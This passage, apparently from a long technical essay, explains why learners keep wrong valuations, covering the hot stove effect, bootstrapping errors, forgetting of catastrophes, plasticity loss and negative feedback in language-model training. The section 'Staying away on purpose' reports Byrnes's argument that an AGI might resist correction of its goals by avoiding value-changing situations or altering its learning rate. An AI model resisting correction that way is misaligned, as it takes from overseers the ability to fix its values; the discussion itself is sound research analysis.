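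It can't explain the rush to the lever. Robinson and Berridge found signs that dopamine regions were involved. In separate rats, they measured Fos, a protein that builds up in neurons after they are active. When rats that were short of salt saw the salt lever, Fos rose by more than 450% in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons lie, and by as much as 1,700% in part of the nucleus accumbens. But Fos builds up over many minutes, so it can't show whether dopamine rose in the second or so after the lever appeared. Cone and colleagues measured dopamine on that timescale, though in different rats and with a different procedure.

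The results would be compatible if the rat's first approach to the lever doesn't depend on a burst of dopamine at the cue. A prediction of salt could reach the inborn circuits by another route and make the lever attractive, with the dopamine burst appearing only after the rat has tasted salt and liked it. Dopamine may also do more than correct stored values. Fry, Russell and colleagues, in *Devaluing memories of reward*, propose that it helps devalue the remembered sensory features of a reward, which is closer to changing what the rat expects to taste than to changing the cue's stored value.

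## Why do some wrong valuations survive experience?

After seven shocked pellets, the rat in the earlier example valued a pellet at −0.04 and stopped eating them. Suppose the experimenter now switches off the shock. A pellet is worth +1 again, but the rat still values it at −0.04, which is less than the 0 it assigns to leaving the pellet alone, so it keeps refusing and never learns that the shock is gone. An error in the other direction wouldn't last, because a rat that wrongly valued a shocked pellet at +0.04 would eat it, get a shock and lower the value.

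An agent that avoids whatever it rates badly corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on one again, even a cold one.

### Ten more samples or one

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that sampling an option less after a bad start is enough for a wrong valuation to persist, even if the agent doesn't avoid the option completely.

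In Denrell's example, the payoffs of an option follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each learner samples two payoffs. If their average is positive, the learner takes ten more samples, and if it is negative, only one more. The learner then averages all the payoffs it has sampled. The expected value of this final average is −0.141, even though the true mean is 0.

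To see why, take a learner whose first average is +1. Its first two payoffs add up to 2, and the next ten add nothing on average, so its final average should be about 2/12, or 0.17. A learner whose first average is −1 should end at about −2/3, because one further payoff hardly dilutes the bad start. Both starts are equally likely. Across all learners, the first average lies 0.56 from zero on average, which gives:

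| First two payoffs | Average so far | Further samples | Expected final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (half of learners) | +0.56 | 10 | +0.09 |
| Negative (half of learners) | −0.56 | 1 | −0.38 |
| All learners | 0 | | −0.14 |

If k is the number of first samples, h the number of further samples after a good start, l the number after a bad one, and σ the standard deviation, the general formula is:

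E[final average] = −σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)]

The bias disappears if h and l are equal, and becomes positive if the learner takes more samples of options that start badly than of those that start well. The size of the bias grows with the noise, and the expected average is −0.705 when σ = 5. The bias fades with enough samples of both kinds.

Denrell reports that 58.7% of learners end with a valuation below zero (an exact calculation gives 58.5%). About 37% of the learners who start above zero fall below it during their ten further samples, while only about 20% of those who start below zero rise above it after their one further sample.

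The same bias affects a learner with a fixed learning rate, like the TD learners in earlier sections, if its starting value is correct. The bias can also look like prejudice. After a bad experience with graduates of one university, a firm may hire fewer of them and continue to underrate them, even if it correctly judges the people it does hire.

### Does a Bayesian learner avoid the bias?

Unlike a simple average, a Bayesian learner's estimate takes into account how much evidence it rests on. The learner starts with a prior, a belief about how good options generally are, and relies on it less as evidence accumulates. Suppose the true means of different options are normally distributed around 0 with a variance of 1, and single payoffs vary around an option's true mean, also with a variance of 1. After n samples with an average of x̄, the learner's estimate is x̄ × n/(n + 1), which is three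 quarters of the average after three samples and twelve thirteenths after twelve.

The average final belief across all such learners is exactly 0, the mean of the prior, whatever rule sets the number of samples. A rational learner can't expect its next samples to move its belief in a particular direction, because if it did, it would already have moved its belief that way.

However, 53.4% of these learners end with a belief below 0, and 57.7% do if the payoffs have a variance of 5. The learners with negative beliefs have taken few samples, so their estimates stay close to 0. Fewer learners have positive beliefs, but those beliefs are based on more samples and can be more extreme, so they offset the negative beliefs in the average.

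Most learners end up thinking that their option is worse than the average option, which Denrell describes as underestimating it. But a Bayesian learner in this example is as likely to overestimate the true value of its own option as to underestimate it.

### Paying to find out

The bias in simple averages also affects algorithms that explore deliberately. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) found it in several standard algorithms for bandits, tasks in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. Options with a strong negative bias also had a low chance of being sampled again. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) adds that this result holds for a fixed option at a fixed time. Stopping an experiment when an option looks good, or reporting only the winning option, pushes the estimate upwards, and the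 net bias can go either way.

Exploration lets an agent correct an underestimate. The simplest way to encourage it is to start with optimistic values. If no payoff exceeds 1 and every option starts at 5, each option the agent tries pays less than expected, so the agent keeps switching until all the values have come down. A higher learning rate for better-than-expected outcomes than for worse ones also helps. But the effect of optimistic starting values is temporary. They wouldn't help the rat, because the shock stopped after the rat had learned its values.

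An exploration bonus lasts longer. A common version adds this to the value of each option before the agent chooses:

c√(ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of choices so far, n is how often the agent has chosen this option, and c sets the strength of the bonus. When the agent ignores an option, n stays the same while t rises, so the option's bonus slowly grows. If the rat uses c = 0.1 from the moment it starts refusing pellets, it refuses about 40 before trying one. If the shock is gone, the pellet's value rises to +0.06 and the rat keeps eating. If the shock is still there, the value falls to −0.14 and the rat doesn't try again for about five million trials, though a larger c would shorten both waits.

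The bonus depends only on counts, so it is the same for an option that was slightly disappointing and one that was nearly fatal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shock has gone, 100 pellets are still to come, and a shock counts as a loss of 1. Trying one pellet then gains 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1 = 9.1 on average. If the bad outcome would wreck a robot or injure somebody, the average can easily be negative, and a lasting underestimate may be the less harmful mistake.

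### Updates that copy a wrong value

Trying an option corrects its estimated value only if the update uses the actual outcome. This happens in a bandit, where an agent that chooses an overrated option receives less reward than predicted and lowers its estimate. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call this corrective feedback and argue that bootstrapping can remove it. If the estimate for the next state is wrong, further visits to the preceding state only make its estimate reflect that error more closely.

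One example is a tree with seven states: a root, two middle states and four leaves. The agent goes left or right until it reaches a leaf, where it receives a reward and the episode ends. Only the leaves have targets that are certain to be right. But an agent that chooses at random visits the root in every episode, each middle state in half of them and each leaf in a quarter. The leaves therefore get the fewest updates, and the root gets many updates towards values that are still wrong.

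A learner with a separate entry for every state would eventually correct its wrong values. In the example, however, some states share parameters, as they would in a neural network. Updating one state towards a wrong value therefore changes the values of other states, including some that were already correct, and learning doesn't settle. If the learner instead updates the leaves first, then the middle and then the root, it needs only a few rounds to learn the correct values.

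Kumar and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 generalises the example to a family of tasks with two actions and 2ᴴ states, where H corresponds to the depth of the tree. On these tasks, Q-learning that trains on the states its policies visit needs at least on the order of γ^(−H) rounds to reach the correct values, if it reaches them at all. This holds even if the learner sees every transition, fits its targets exactly in each round, and has features that can represent the correct values almost perfectly, and a replay buffer doesn't help. For γ = 0.9, γ^(−H) is about 194 when H = 50 and about 38,000 when H = 100.

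Those numbers are less alarming than they look, because a tree with H = 50 has about 10¹⁵ states. The bound is still serious because a good order of updates needs only a polynomial number of rounds in H. The theorem concerns tasks built to be difficult, so it doesn't show that learning is this slow in ordinary ones. But Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem in small simulated tasks where they supplied every transition. The error in the values sometimes rose for long periods or settled well above zero.

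DisCor (distribution correction) tries to imitate the good order by giving each transition a weight:

w(s, a) ∝ exp(−γΔ(s′, a′)/τ)

Δ(s′, a′) estimates how wrong the value of the next state and action is, and τ (tau) controls how strongly the weights differ. A second network learns Δ by adding up the errors along the way:

Δ(s, a) ← |Q(s, a) − target| + γΔ(s′, a′)

At a leaf, the target is just the reward, so Δ for what follows is 0 and the weight is 1. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, a transition into a state with Δ = 2 gets a weight of e^(−1.8), or about 0.17. Once the values near the leaves improve, Δ falls there, and transitions from the states above get more weight.

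Kumar and colleagues added DisCor to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for controlling continuous movements such as those of a robot arm. On ten simulated manipulation tasks learned together, the success rate was 50% higher than with SAC alone, and the agent made progress on seven tasks instead of three. DisCor helped only a little on easier standard benchmarks, which SAC already handled well. It did even better when it used the true errors instead of the estimate Δ, which suggests that the principle is sound but the estimate limits performance.

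### What later work kept and changed

*SUNRISE* (2020) points out that mistakes in DisCor's error estimate, Δ, can spread just as mistakes in the values do, because the second network also learns by bootstrapping. *SUNRISE* instead trains several value networks and gives less weight to targets on which they disagree.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Regret Minimization Experience Replay in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, keep the preference for accurate values but show that it can waste updates. In their five-state example, going left ends the episode with a reward of 2. Going right brings 1 and leads to the next state, and an agent that always goes right collects 5 in total. DisCor concentrates on left because nothing follows it, which makes its target more reliable. The agent's values become accurate faster than with unweighted updates, but it takes longer to find the best policy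 because it is refining the values of actions it shouldn't take. Liu and colleagues therefore also favour transitions that the current policy is likely to visit and those with large errors. One version of their method drops the second network and assumes that states closer to the end of an episode have more accurate values.

More recent work has shifted from reweighting the updates to shortening the chain of estimates. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) used a "combination lock", a row of hundreds or thousands of states. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The paper compared one-step targets with targets that add up 64 real rewards before using an estimate. The TD errors were similar, but the one-step learner's estimates were much further from the true values, and the gap grew with distance from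 the end.

A small TD error can hide a large value error for a simple reason, which Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, set out exactly. Take a fixed sequence of states with no randomness, no discounting and a correct final value. The learned value of each state equals the reward plus the next learned value, minus whatever TD error δ remains. The true value equals the reward plus the next true value. Subtracting one from the other gives:

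error in V(s_t) = −(δ_t + δ_(t+1) + … + δ_(H−1))

If each of 1,000 steps has a remaining TD error of −0.01, the first state's value is 10 too high, even though the average squared error, which training measures, is only 0.0001. If the signs of the errors are instead random and independent, the errors partly cancel and the first state's value is typically off by about 0.3.

Park and colleagues trained four standard methods on up to a billion recorded steps from simulated robots, but the methods couldn't solve all four of the hardest tasks. Increasing the networks to 591 million parameters helped only somewhat. Multi-step targets improved results substantially on many tasks with the original network size. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) explains this gain with a bound on accumulated error that scales with 1/(1 − γʰ), where h is the number of steps each target spans. At γ = 0.99, this factor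 is 100 for single-step targets and about 10.5 for ten-step targets.

But a longer target also includes the results of any bad actions in the recorded data. Xu and colleagues' method extends a target through a recorded action only if the agent values that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. Otherwise it uses a one-step target. Across six groups of simulated robot tasks, its success rate averaged 74%, compared with 49% for the best method with fixed-length targets. Yet 77% of its targets were still one step long, so the benefit came from choosing which targets to extend. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, the method relies on the agent's own ranking of actions. If the agent underrates a good action, the good results that followed it won't raise the values of earlier states until the action's own value has risen.

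Q-learning also creates new errors by taking the maximum over noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are each worth 0, and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 three times out of four, so it averages +0.5, and Q-learning passes this overestimate back to earlier states. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes how overestimation can reinforce itself in a network. A reward raises the value of an action in one state, the network generalises the increase to the same action in the next state, and the maximum then selects it there. In an idealised case where the learner keeps replaying one transition, the inflation has a finite limit.

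### Forgetting why something was dangerous

Avoidance can also have the opposite result from the hot stove effect, because a network that stops visiting a penalised state may lose the penalty while it trains on other states. (A table would keep it.)

In the earlier example, a high and a low tone each had their own weight and also shared one. Penalties after the high tone had left its value at −1 and the low tone's at 0. Suppose the rat now avoids the high tone, while food keeps following the low tone. The low tone's value climbs back to 1, and half of that rise comes from the shared weight. The high tone's value therefore rises from −1 to −0.5, although it hasn't sounded since the rat began avoiding it.

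Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, showed that an agent can completely unlearn how to avoid a mistake. In their game *Adventure Seeker*, a player moves left or right on a hill and earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. A deep Q-network quickly learned to stay near the top without falling. With further training, it began moving right from every position and fell again, because its replay buffer had filled with safe steps, in which higher was always better, and no longer contained the falls. A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because the network still forgets the penalty once the falls leave the buffer. Keeping every experience only helps for a while, because falls become a vanishingly small share of the data.

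As Lipton and colleagues put it, a self-driving car with this problem would have to hit a few pedestrians periodically to remember that it shouldn't. Their remedy, intrinsic fear, is a second network that estimates the probability F(s′) of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. The Q-learning target then becomes:

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here λ is the strength of the fear, not the trace setting from an earlier section. The fear network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states from separate stores. The store of dangerous states never discards anything, which is practical as long as catastrophes are rare.

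In *Adventure Seeker*, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying the catastrophes more often didn't improve on the ordinary network, so the warning about nearby states seems to matter. When agents had to balance a pole on a cart, a five-step warning often came too late to keep the pole from falling, so Lipton and colleagues lengthened it to 20 steps. Intrinsic fear raised scores on the Atari games *Asteroids* and *Seaquest*. It also reduced the number of lives lost on *Asteroids*, but left it about the same on *Seaquest*.

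The method requires someone to tell the agent which states count as catastrophes, and it changes what the agent maximises. Lipton and colleagues prove that with rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward falls by at most λε, where ε is the probability that the best policy visits a danger zone. This guarantee can be weak, since with the λ of 40 they used in *Adventure Seeker*, an ε of 0.01 allows a loss of 0.4. If the agent never discards stored danger states, the hot stove effect returns, because the agent will keep avoiding a place after it has become safe.

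### Networks that stop learning

An agent's network can also lose the ability to learn, even when the agent visits the right states and the targets are correct. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) describes it as a gradual decline in an agent's ability to adapt and says its precise cause is unknown. One form is primacy bias, in which an agent fits its early experiences too closely and learns less from later ones. If those early experiences were unusually bad, this bias could preserve a wrong valuation despite plenty of evidence against it.

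Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure plasticity directly. They take the network's present outputs, add a random offset to each one, and train the network towards the new targets for a fixed number of steps. Plasticity is the fraction of the initial error that this removes:

P = (error before − error after) / error before

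If the error drops from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. This measure was used on SAC agents that learned to move three simulated bodies while random noise disturbed their observations or actions. Some agents had their networks reset to random weights every 200,000 steps of a million-step run. Each reset erases what the network has learned, but the network can then relearn from stored experience without training on the oldest samples first.

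On the two harder tasks, resets improved final performance, and their advantage grew as the observations became noisier. On the easier task, noise could help preserve plasticity. Plasticity fell the most early in training. But in the hardest noisy conditions, agents failed mainly because their values became unstable and diverged, which is again a bootstrapping problem, rather than because they gradually lost plasticity. Resets are also risky for an agent like Lipton and colleagues' climber. If the buffer no longer contains its falls, a reset erases whatever the network had retained from them.

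*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes two mechanisms for plasticity loss and focuses on one, a weakening of the gradients that change the network's weights. Its proposed remedy changes how much each training sample counts. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that the amount of random variation in a PPO agent's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. The amount of exploration may therefore influence both which values an agent tests and how well it can revise them afterwards.

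### Staying away on purpose

In all these cases, the agent unintentionally fails to revise a value. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes a deliberate version in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. He expects that smoking would be rewarding enough, rather than unpleasant, to create a desire for more that he doesn't want to have.

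Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". It differs from the hot stove effect because the agent may be right about the reward it is missing. The agent also has to predict how an experience would change its values and judge the result by its current values, which a simple TD learner can't do. An agent that only planned for the highest predicted reward would smoke if it expected enough pleasure from it.

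Byrnes expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it learns its desires from reward as the brain does, to resist changes to those desires by default. Byrnes argues that an agent with a goal for the distant future will usually achieve less of it if it stops wanting it. In his example, a man who has spent years campaigning to prevent nuclear war is offered a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. The man refuses because his project would suffer. An AGI might similarly protect its goals by avoiding situations that would change them, or more directly by changing its own learning rate. This would be good for its designers if it already had the values they wanted, but bad if they were trying to correct its values.

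This argument concerns a kind of system that nobody has built, and Byrnes considers its conclusion a strong default rather than a certainty. An agent can have several desires, some of which may favour change. People often resist attempts to change what they care about, and teenagers may dread becoming conservative in old age. Yet many people whose desires have changed over decades feel that they have become wiser. A cynic could reply that they are judging the change by the values it gave them, and had no choice about it anyway. Byrnes grants that the cynic may be right, but still takes their experience as evidence that intelligent and ambitious agents don't always try to keep their values fixed. Some agents may also be unable to prevent a change they don't want.

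## What does negative feedback do to a language model?

When a rat learns that a food pellet comes with a shock, it can lower the value it has stored for the pellet. Many current methods for training language models instead respond to a bad answer by changing the policy directly, which makes the model less likely to give that answer again. These methods keep no values, either in a table or in a network.

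### Policy gradients and advantages

A policy gradient method lets the model answer a question, scores the answer, and changes the network's parameters θ (theta) by:

Δθ = αA∇log π(answer)

Here π(answer) is the probability that the model gives this answer, and ∇log π(answer) is the direction in parameter space that raises its logarithm fastest. A is the advantage, the reward minus a baseline. The update makes the answer more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative.

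Classically, an action's advantage is its value minus the value of the state, Q(s, a) − V(s). Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let Gains FADE* that the "advantages" now used for language models rarely match this definition. These advantages are just weights that determine how much each attempt counts.

In GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, the baseline is the average reward of several attempts at the same question. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) attributes GRPO's wide use to its not needing a separate value model. The group average is a rough estimate of V for that question, and GRPO discards the estimate after the update. Negative feedback still means "worse than expected". With rewards of 1 and 0, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.875 if the other seven attempts were right, but −0.125 if only one was. If all eight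 attempts fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

The reward usually comes from a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running code against tests. Researchers call training with such rewards "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR).

### One penalty and three answers

Suppose a model gives three possible answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It computes these from three raw scores, called logits, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, derive how one update changes the logit of answer k:

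Δz_k = ηA(1[k was sampled] − p_k)

The term in square brackets is 1 for the answer the model gave and 0 for the others, p_k is the probability of answer k, and η (eta) is the step size. If η = 1 and the model receives A = −1 for giving the first answer, the three logits change by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. Multiplying the old probabilities by the exponentials of these changes gives 0.402, 0.405 and 0.111, and dividing by their total gives the new probabilities, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12.

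The penalty reduced the first answer's probability by 0.16. Of that, 0.14 went to the second answer and 0.02 to the third. The feedback did not favour the second answer, which gained more because the model already gave it a higher probability than the third. If the third answer is correct, most of the probability removed from the first answer went to another wrong answer.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
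|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| First answer penalised | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Then second answer penalised too | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| First answer rewarded instead | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Third answer penalised instead | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

After a second penalty, this time for the second answer, the first answer is more likely than it was at the start. More surprisingly, in the last row, penalising the third answer makes the second less likely. Penalising an unlikely answer can shift probability to the most likely answer from all the others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect.

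Real training uses much smaller steps, so the average over many attempts matters more than any single update. Suppose the third answer is right and each wrong answer gets −1. The model gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 30%, so the average changes in the logits are:

- First answer: 0.6 × (−0.4) + 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.06
- Second answer: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.7) = −0.03
- Third answer: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = +0.09

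Many small penalties therefore raise the probability of the right answer. Giving right answers +1 and wrong answers 0 produces the same average update as giving right answers 0 and wrong answers −1, because subtracting a constant from every reward changes the noise in the updates but not their average direction. If training on right answers and training on wrong answers lead to different models, the cause must be something the average update doesn't capture, such as the small number of attempts per question or the reuse of the same answers for several updates.

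A penalty also works differently in a language model than in a table of values. In the table, the pellet's value falls towards −1 and stops there, and no other value has to change. A penalised answer's logit has no such target, so it keeps falling each time the model gives the answer and receives −1. Because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, lowering one always raises at least one other.

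### Training on wrong answers alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one version of each model only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong ones. They used two open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, which attempted each of 7,500 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset eight times.

They then tested the models on new MATH problems and on two mathematics competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC23. The measure was pass@k, the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

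| | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME, k = 1 | AIME, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

With one attempt per problem, the model trained only on negative feedback did nearly as well as GRPO. With 256 attempts, it did at least as well as the untrained model on all three tests, while training on right answers alone made the model worse. The AIME gap at 256 attempts, 53.3% versus 46.7%, is less impressive than it looks because it amounts to two of the competition's 30 problems.

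Zhu and colleagues explain this by the effects of individual updates. Rewarding one correct solution lowers the logits of all the alternatives, including other correct ones, so the model keeps repeating the solutions it found first. Penalising a wrong solution raises the alternatives in proportion to the probabilities the model already gave them. A penalty has little effect on tokens the model already gives a probability near 1, so it should leave basic grammar and arithmetic intact. Once the model stops making a mistake, the penalties for it stop. On this account, penalties bring out abilities the model already has without adding new ones.

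The results for Qwen3-4B support this. The model has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length, and a non-thinking mode. In thinking mode, it solved 94.5% of MATH problems on the first attempt. After training only on wrong answers in non-thinking mode, it solved 94.0% in that mode. Training only on right answers did not improve its performance.

Zhu and colleagues also tried multiplying the rewards for correct answers by 0.1. The resulting model matched the best MATH score at one attempt (76.6%) and had the highest AIME score at every number of attempts above one.

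### Does this work for other models?

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from the same comparison on three models. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on either right or wrong answers alone improved the training reward, but training on both improved it more. At 32 attempts, training on wrong answers alone matched DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses both. On a model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, training on either kind alone made performance worse.

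Qwen3-8B-Base began to guess answers without working them out when it was trained only on right answers. With only wrong answers, it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. The second failure would be expected if penalties keep taking probability from likely tokens and most of the alternatives make no sense. Zhu and colleagues' result may therefore depend on using a model whose second and third most likely tokens are already good.

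Tang and colleagues found that the ratio between rewards and penalties mattered more than the size of either. Doubling the weight of right answers had about the same effect as halving the weight of wrong ones. Models did best on held-out problems when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones.

In longer training, though, giving more weight to failures can make a model worse. Decugis and colleagues trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems. Runs that weighted failures more heavily improved quickly at first, but later their rewards and the share of problems they could solve in 100 attempts both fell. This is seemingly because wrong answers have little in common, so their updates mostly cancel out when added together. The remaining update is a single change to the output layer, roughly "avoid tokens that aren't code", after which the 7-billion-parameter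 model could hardly learn anything else.

Their remedy, FADE, starts with equal weights and concentrates on hard problems. It shifts weight towards failures only after the model's answers have become much less varied. The 7-billion-parameter model reached its best single-attempt score 20,000 steps sooner than with the best fixed weighting, and the larger model 2,000 steps sooner.

### When only a rejection is reliable

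A failed test proves that a program has a bug, but a passed test doesn't prove that the program is correct. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how often this matters. When Qwen3-4B's programs passed the public tests, 21% were still wrong on one set of programming problems and 65% on another. GRPO would reward all of them. (Models that learn to exploit such gaps are a subject for the next section.)

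Xu and colleagues' method, NOPO, penalises the rejected answers and never rewards the accepted ones. It has two safeguards against pushing the model towards nonsense. It multiplies each penalty by the share of attempts in the group that passed, so a question on which every attempt fails causes no update. It also compares the model's probability for the wrong answer, π, with a reference model's probability, π_ref. In the simplest setting, this multiplies the strength of the penalty by:

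2π / (π + π_ref)

This is 1 when the two probabilities are equal, and about 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as under the reference model. A penalised answer therefore has something like a stopping point, which it lacks under an ordinary penalty.

Qwen3-4B's scores on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, show both the benefit and the cost:

| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
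|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

GRPO is clearly better here when only a single answer is needed, but NOPO is much better when the model can make many attempts and there is some way to pick out the right one. NOPO's gains also carried over to three sets of programming problems that the model hadn't trained on, where it averaged 29.5% at 16 attempts, compared with 23.3% for GRPO and 23.7% before training. NOPO helped least when a language model checked mathematics for errors, and that checker caught only about one wrong answer in ten.

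Xu and colleagues conclude that NOPO lets the model solve problems that it could not solve before. That would contradict the view that penalties only bring out existing knowledge. But a solution that the original model produces once in 10,000 attempts would appear in only about 5% of sets of 512 attempts, so some of the "new" solutions may have been very rare in the original model.

### Good answers that share too much with bad ones

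In an earlier section, a penalty after the high tone also lowered the value of the low tone because the two shared a weight. A language model's answers share far more weights, so penalizing one answer can also make others less likely.

Training on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, can make even the preferred response less likely. This effect first attracted attention in direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's. The ratio can rise while both probabilities fall. If the preferred response drops from 0.4 to 0.2 and the rejected one from 0.2 to 0.02, the ratio rises from 2 to 10, but the model now gives the preferred response half as often. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect likelihood displacement.

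The effect of negative feedback depends on which answers gain the probability that others lose. Razin and colleagues trained small models on a single question with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely. "No" and "Never" have similar representations inside the model, so lowering the probability of "Never" also lowered the probability of "No".

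The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They then measured how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses in each training pair were, and removed the pairs whose responses were most similar. This prevented the drop, and worked better than adding ordinary training on the preferred responses.

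GRPO has a milder form of the problem. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a model one GRPO update on a single question, measured how much more likely its correct answers had become, and reset it before the next question. For some questions, the correct answers became hardly more likely, or even less likely. When the researchers left out the penalties, the likelihood of many of these answers increased several times as much.

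The wrong answers to such questions were often nearly right. Asked how many primes below 30 are odd, the model lists the primes correctly and writes that it needs the odd ones, but then leaves out 29 and answers 8 instead of 9. As in long tasks, GRPO penalises the correct steps along with the mistake, even though a right answer would also contain those steps.

Removing the penalties altogether lowered the average score on five mathematics tests from 41.1% to 39.8%. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty on tokens that strongly resembled parts of the correct answers, which raised the average for every model they tried by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The evidence for the largest gain is weak, however, because it came almost entirely from one competition, where the score rose from 35% to 47.5%, or five more problems out of 40.

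*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) found that models learned more from wrong answers with plausible reasoning than from ordinary wrong answers, which often left them worse than standard reinforcement learning did. This seems to conflict with Deng and colleagues' results, because plausible wrong answers share the most with correct ones. Both findings can be true if a plausible wrong answer shows exactly where the reasoning fails, but does harm when the penalty also falls on everything around the mistake.

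### How training runs collapse

Displacement can end a training run for agents that use tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions with a search engine. All four versions they tried with GRPO collapsed within 300 steps.

In one run, the probability of correct responses began to fall long before the reward did. It stayed flat at first, then declined slowly between steps 60 and 120 while the reward was still rising. After that it dropped sharply, the updates became enormous, and the model started to produce nonsense. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a correct attempt. GRPO was therefore penalising good searches because of what the model did afterwards.

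The decline then reinforced itself. As a model assigns lower probabilities to its responses, each penalty has a larger effect and lowers those probabilities further. In the three-answer formula, a penalty changes the sampled answer's logit by 1 − p, which is 0.01 for an answer with a probability of 0.99 and 0.99 for one with a probability of 0.01.

The researchers added a term to the training objective that penalizes drops in the probability of responses that were at least as good as average. It applies only when a whole action has become less likely, and only to the tokens responsible. A weak version delayed the collapse from about step 200 to 220, while one 20 times stronger prevented it. With the added term, the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.48 on seven question-answering tests, compared with 0.35 for GRPO's best results before it collapsed. PPO, which learns a value network,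 scored 0.43 and is generally more stable on this kind of task, so doing without stored values makes training less stable.

The effect of a penalty depends partly on how likely the penalised token was. YSS and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics while allowing only certain tokens to affect it. Penalising only likely tokens made the text increasingly random. Penalising only unlikely ones improved the results at first, but eventually made the model repeat itself with high confidence. These findings partly contradict Zhu and colleagues' argument that penalties don't disrupt tokens the model is confident about. Rewards can also do damage, since rewarding only unlikely tokens caused a collapse too.

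Their solution, WAPO, drops all penalties and trains the model only on above-average answers. It was stable with three models and did better than the alternatives on questions that required several searches. On mathematics it roughly matched them, but some of what the models learned transferred less well. After training on other problems, Qwen3-4B scored 38.4% on AIME 2025 with WAPO and 45.1% with GRPO.

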